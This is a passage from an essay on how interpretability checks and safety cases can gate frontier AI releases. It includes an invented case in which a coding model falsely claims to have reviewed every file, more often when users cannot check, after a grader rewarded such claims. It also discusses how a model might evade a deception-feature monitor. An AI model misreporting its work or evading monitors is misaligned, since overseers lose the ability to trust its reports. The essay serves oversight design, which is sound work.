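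Outside reproduction is valuable, but in this scheme the verifier runs the developer's own code and so repeats the developer's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter in circuit discovery, a method for finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. Mahale applied the method to one task in GPT-2 small, a very small model, using thousands of combinations of settings from published work. In 73% of pairs, the two combinations led to different descriptions of how the model worked. The most common description placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones. Holding the most influential setting constant lowered the disagreement only to 59%.

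Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if the most common conclusion accounts for a set share of all reasonable analyses. The lowest share he considers is 80%, but in his own study the most common conclusion accounted for only 41%. This result suggests that a second team should make its own analytic choices, though nobody has repeated the study on a frontier model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points out that the second team would have no standard procedure to follow.

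### Internal evidence in safety cases

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case, a type of structured argument, before some releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that industries from carmaking to healthcare also use safety cases. A reading of a model's internals could serve as evidence for one of the claims in a safety case.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) and listed only six that explicitly use evidence about a model's mechanisms. They think such evidence supports causal arguments especially well. In these arguments, a developer explains why something went wrong and shows that it has removed the cause. They expect evidence to be independent, recent, reproducible and representative, but don't say how much of each is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)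 likewise finds little guidance on how to fit the results of risk analyses into safety cases.

Roger Grosse of Anthropic has sketched a safety case with something close to a veto. It relies on "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these features activate more than a handful of times while the model is in use, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Goldowsky-Dill, who led the deception-probe study, asked how anyone would find such features. Sparse autoencoders learn features from examples, and there are almost no examples of a feature that almost never activates in a sound model. Researchers could collect examples by prompting or steering a model to misbehave, but they would then have to show that the feature also works when a model misbehaves unprompted. He thought they could probably gather enough evidence to show that it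 likely does, but not enough to be highly confident.

A reply to Goldowsky-Dill agreed that this was an open problem and suggested sounding the alarm only if the harmful-plan feature was active and the features for a fictional character's thoughts were not. That would remove an obvious source of false alarms, but a model that treated its own plan as a story could escape detection. According to a discussion of *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse's post isn't Anthropic's official plan, and Grosse admits in it that none of the sketches fully succeeds.

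A full safety case also takes too long to write after an alarm. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4 that took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. A developer that wants to resolve an alarm in two weeks needs to decide in advance which claims the alarm would undermine.

### Gates that a missing check can close

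A release rule also has to cover cases where a check never ran. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a gate for tests of AI agents. It blocks the release if an agent takes a risky step, such as transferring money, and no identified monitor scored that step. In one synthetic example, the monitor had scored only one of three risky steps, so the gate blocked the release. Passing the gate shows that every risky step was scored, but not that the scores were right.

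*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a similar gate for software written by agents. The gate blocks the software when evidence is missing or a signature fails. The paper warns that the code-hosting site GitHub counts a required check as passed if someone skipped it. *AgentAssay* (2026) is less strict and calls for human review when results are inconclusive or coverage is poor.

A developer could combine the two approaches. If a check hasn't run, staff can run it, so there is little reason to release the model first. If it has run but the result is unclear, a person has to decide whether to release the model.

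### Minimum requirements for each role

The table sets minimums for the four roles a check can have. Where an entry names a source, the figure or test comes from that source, which proposed it for a different purpose. A dagger (†) marks an inference that no published standard supports.

| Role | Error rates | Causal test | Independent replication | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt an investigation | Few enough false alarms for staff to examine each one† | None† | None† | Has led staff to at least one problem they could confirm† |
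| One piece of evidence | Both error rates known at the threshold in use, on matched cases† | Beats random directions on matched prompts† | A colleague gets the same reading from written instructions† | Improves on a monitor that sees only the text, as Gao requires |
| Hold | Flags at most 10% of sound models†, shown by Gao's minimum of 29 without a false alarm; flags at least 50% of flawed ones† | Changing the feature has more effect than the strongest matched control, as in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* | A second team agrees under 80% of reasonable settings, Mahale's lowest standard | Catches some flawed models that pass behavioural tests† |
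| Veto | Flags at most 1% of sound models†, which takes 299 without a false alarm by Gao's formula; flags at least 80% of flawed ones, Gao's minimum | As for a hold, in the exact version up for release†, with an effect of 1.5 standard deviations, from Seth and Sankarapu | An outside verifier repeats the work and publishes the result, from Seth and Sankarapu; agreement under 95% of settings, Mahale's highest standard | Catches flawed models that pass both behavioural tests and a full investigation† |

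The error rates for a hold follow from the earlier cost example, in which a hold was worthwhile once the chance of a flaw passed about 4%. A check that flags 50% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones has a likelihood ratio of 5. If 1% of models are flawed, an alarm from this check raises the chance of a flaw to 4.8%, just enough to justify a hold. With the veto's error rates, an alarm would raise it to about 45%.

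A developer would probably have to include older, smaller and open-weight models to find even 29 sound ones that were trained independently. It would then have to assume that the check makes similar mistakes on those models and on its newest one.

### An alarm from start to finish

In an invented case, a developer is about to release a coding model. One of its checks uses a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deceiving the user", and it has met the requirements for a hold with exactly the minimum error rates. The developer wrote down the check's context of use, along with these rules:

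- The check raises an alarm if the feature passes its threshold in at least 20 of 2,000 audit conversations. All 2,000 must produce a reading.
- An alarm stops the release, and wider use by staff, for up to 14 days.
- The chief safety officer, whom the rule identifies by name, makes the decision. She has a named deputy, and neither of them is responsible for the launch date.
- If the evidence is still unclear on day 14, the developer may offer the model only in a limited release.
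- Anyone who overrules her must first sign a written reason.

The feature passes its threshold in 31 conversations, and the hold begins.

On days 1 and 2, an engineer verifies that the readings came from the exact version up for release and that nobody changed the threshold. A second analyst repeats the check from the written instructions and counts 30 conversations. If they had found a software error, they would have logged it and closed the matter here.

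On days 3 and 4, the researchers look for harmless causes. Two people read the 31 conversations, mixed with flagged conversations from sound models so that the readers can't tell which model wrote which. In 19, the model was writing fiction or explaining how scams work. In the other 12, it told a user that it had reviewed every file in a project. When the readers also remove fiction and talk of scams from the sound models' flagged conversations, none of those models has more than 3 left, so the alarm stands. The researchers then write matched versions of the 12 conversations in which the model really had read every file. The feature passes its threshold in only one, so it isn't just responding to the subject of code review.

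The company's behavioural tests had missed the problem because they graded the model's messages without comparing them with the log of files it opened. The log shows that the model skipped some files in each of the 12 conversations. Its claims were therefore false, but it may have lost track of what it had read.

**On days 5 to 9, the researchers run targeted behavioural tests.** If the model is misleading people strategically, it should do so more often when they can't catch it. The researchers give it 200 review tasks in which the user can see the log and 200 in which the user can't. They decide beforehand that a difference of at least 5 percentage points in the rate of false claims will count as a positive result. The model makes false claims in 2 of the tasks where the user can see the log and 18 of those where the user can't, a difference of 8 points. In earlier trials, tests of this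 kind caught 80% of flawed models and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones.

**From day 7 to day 11, the developer searches the training data.** Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on how to catch and correct misaligned models, recommends reading training logs and data and repeating tests on earlier snapshots to look for the immediate cause of a warning sign. The developer finds a set of training tasks whose automatic grader gave full marks to any report that claimed a complete review. The false claims first appear in snapshots saved after the developer added those tasks.

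On day 12, the safety officer updates the probability of a serious flaw, which the alarm had raised from 1% to 4.8%. The targeted tests' result has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability to 29%, assuming that the tests' errors are independent of the feature's. If the tests had found nothing, the probability would have fallen to 1.1%. The training data makes a flaw even more likely, but the safety officer leaves it out of the calculation because nobody has measured how often such a search turns up a harmless coincidence.

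She compares four options, using the costs from the earlier examples: 500 units for a wrong release, 100 for a wrong block, and 20 for limiting a sound model, with 80% less harm if the model is flawed. Retraining costs 25 units and, she assumes, removes the flaw nine times in ten. The table gives the expected cost of each option:

| Option | Tests find nothing (1.1%) | Tests are unclear (4.8%) | Tests are positive (29%) |
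|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 6 | 24 | 144 |
| Limited release | 21 | 24 | 43 |
| Retraining | 26 | 27 | 39 |
| Block | 99 | 95 | 71 |

On day 13, the safety officer chooses to retrain the model. This is better than a limited release only if the repair works at least 87% of the time, and she expects that mainly because of what was found in the training data. Without a known cause, a limited release would have been the better choice. The decision also no longer depends on the feature, because anyone can compare the model's claims with the log.

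The developer corrects the grader and retrains from the last snapshot saved before the faulty tasks were introduced. It then repeats the whole assessment and adds a reserved check, one that nobody has used during training or repair. *Putting up Bumpers* warns that a developer with only two or three detection methods could end up with a model that evades them after a handful of such repairs.

The rule for day 14 follows from the middle column of the table. When the tests are unclear, a full release and a limited release have the same expected cost, but the limited release does less damage if the estimates are wrong. If the hold simply expired, the developer could get a full release by investigating slowly, while a hold with no time limit would amount to a veto.

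The chief executive might still prefer a limited release, perhaps because a rival is about to launch. The expected costs are close enough that this would be reasonable. Her written reason should state which evidence she discounts, what would show that she was wrong, and when someone will check. For example, she could release the model only to customers who can see the log, a setting where false claims were rare, and promise to withdraw it if false claims appear in more than 2% of monitored sessions. The safety officer's original recommendation stays in the record.

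Whoever makes the final decision has to understand more than a probability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what that person needs to understand: the decision itself, how people have framed it, the system in its setting, and the reasons for thinking it safe enough. A practical test would be to ask the safety officer to explain, before she signs, why the 19 conversations about fiction and scams didn't settle the matter.

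### How people get around the rule

The simplest way to avoid acting on an alarm is to raise the threshold. After seeing 31 flagged conversations, someone may argue that the new model writes longer answers, so the feature has more chances to activate and the alarm level should be 35. Even if this is correct, the developer would have to test the new level on the validation models and apply it from the next release, while handling the current alarm under the existing level. In Gao's study, for example, the test on the Qwen agent needed at least 40 positive cases, a minimum Gao had set in advance. It produced 38, so Gao reported the evidence as insufficient and didn't add cases or lower the requirement. Gao later changed how the rule treated tied scores, but disclosed the change and confirmed that it altered no decision.

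People can also explain an alarm away. In the invented case, removing the 19 harmless conversations leaves 12, which is below the alarm level of 20. But the developer had set that level using counts that included fiction and talk of scams, so the 12 should be compared with the sound models' maximum of 3. Lee and colleagues warn that reasoning back from an anomaly to its cause invites confirmation bias unless someone cross-checks the explanation. An innocent explanation should therefore have to predict something new. If fiction were the whole cause, the feature would not activate in ordinary coding work, but it did activate there.

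A third mistake is to treat a clean result as clearance. The check in the example misses half of all flawed models, so a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw only from 1% to about 0.6%. A clean result can mean even less if some tests never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate for ordinary software that passed every version for about two weeks. On one recorded run, it ran neither of its two tests for false alarms and only six of its eight consistency tests. The gate counted failures only among tests that produced a result, so a test that never ran couldn't count against the release.

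Jeon's team added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and made the gate compare the number of completed tests with the number expected. Jeon also recommends trying any new gate on a case where none of the tests run. An AI developer could do this in an afternoon by disconnecting its checks on the model's internals and seeing whether the release still goes through.
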